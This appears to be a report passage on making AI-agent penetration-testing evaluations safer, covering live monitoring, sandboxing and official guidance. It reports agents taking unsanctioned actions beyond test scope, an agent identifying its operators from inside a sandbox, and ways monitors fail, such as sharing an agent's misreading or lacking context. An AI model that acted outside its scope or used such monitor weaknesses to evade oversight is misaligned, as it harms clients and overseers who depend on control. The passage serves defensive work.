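Disconnecting an agent from the internet makes the test less realistic. An agent that can't look anything up or download a tool may seem weaker than the same model would be if a criminal used it. An evaluator can supply tools in advance but can't foresee everything the agent will need. If the target of a paid test is on the internet, the operator has to allow connections to the client's addresses and block the rest.

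### Live monitoring

In July, about three days passed between the agents' first unsanctioned action and AISI's security alert, so a faster emergency stop would have made little difference. AISI's new monitoring follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the scope.

People can't do all of this monitoring themselves. Two people could watch each agent run in the university study, but one person would need about 590 hours to read the 212,840 messages from AISI's July runs at ten seconds a message. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that evaluators therefore typically use one advanced model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning.

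Monitoring an agent by reading its reasoning may be getting less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening in the newest models, some faster than AISI had expected. Operators who rely on this method should therefore test the monitor again with each new model.

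Monitoring works best when an agent leaves the scope of the test or is manipulated into an unusual action. It helps less when the agent misreads a reply, because a monitor that reads the same misleading reply may draw the same wrong conclusion. A monitor also needs context. For example, a database login looks routine, so the monitor can recognise a forbidden one only if it has the scope list and the password's record. Requiring the monitor to approve each action slows the test, but reviewing actions afterwards may be too late to prevent harm.

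### Tasks that have a solution

AISI has added checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. These checks address agents leaving the scope of a test, although faulty tasks explain only some of the July incidents.

The check takes expert time and is less suited to tests that have no intended solution. AISI built Zero Energy without a planted route, so evaluators had no such solution to confirm. A paid penetration test also lacks one, because nobody knows beforehand whether the client's system has a weakness that an agent can exploit.

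A more practical rule for paid work is to let the agent finish without finding anything, which worked in Anthropic's replays of one incident. For the database password, the equivalent instruction would be to treat a failed login as an acceptable result, record it and move on. This may reduce coverage, because an agent that is allowed to report no findings might give up on a difficult but real weakness.

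### Containment without trust in the model

AISI now designs its evaluations assuming that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and wants containment to work even if the model tests its boundaries. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes running an agent's tools in a sandbox.

Containing an agent in a sandbox should reduce the damage if it is manipulated or leaves the scope of the test, whether or not the model correctly identifies its surroundings, but it does not make the agent's findings more accurate. The protection also depends on which connections the sandbox permits, and in July AISI's sandboxes permitted open internet access.

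Isolation also doesn't stop an agent from learning about its operator. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and worked out a timeline of some of the research there. A testing company should therefore assume that its agent can find anything left in the sandbox, including notes or passwords from another client.

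Stricter containment reduces both realism and coverage, since the operator may remove a tool, file or connection that the agent needs. The right balance differs between tests. A model with its safeguards switched off, as in AISI's evaluations, needs more isolation than a public model that scans one website.

By October, AISI had completed what it called the first phase of this work, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluations. In August it had also begun checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that staff might have missed, and was still settling the scope of an independent review by METR.

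### Official guidance

On 12 November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. It is for organisations that assess what AI agents can do in cyber security or that plan to use agents in their defences. It focuses on riskier tests, where an agent can run code, use credentials or reach a network, or where the tester has reduced the model's own safeguards.

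The directorate recommends four main actions:

- Before the test, work out how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Give the agent few permissions, and use short-lived credentials that the operator can revoke quickly.
- Rehearse the emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop the test.
- Fix weaknesses in the test environment, and use what incidents reveal to improve later tests.

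The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, a position close to AISI's view of containment. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope soon lost much of its effect, which supports the warning.

These recommendations mostly address agents being manipulated or going outside the test's scope. Short-lived credentials, for example, limit what a thief can do with the account an operator gives the agent, but they don't help with the database password in the earlier example, because the client issued it and only the client can cancel it.

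The directorate's guidance excludes production environments where agents operate, so it doesn't fully cover an agent testing a client's live network. AISI is working on best practice for a different group, the developers of the most advanced models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it hopes this work could later inform formal standards, but it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

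A client who buys an AI-run penetration test can use the contract to limit the agent's network access to the agreed scope, name a person who can stop the agent, and set a date by which the client will change every password the agent found. The UK's rules for human testers, such as getting a supplier's consent and stopping when a service is disrupted, make as much sense for an agent.
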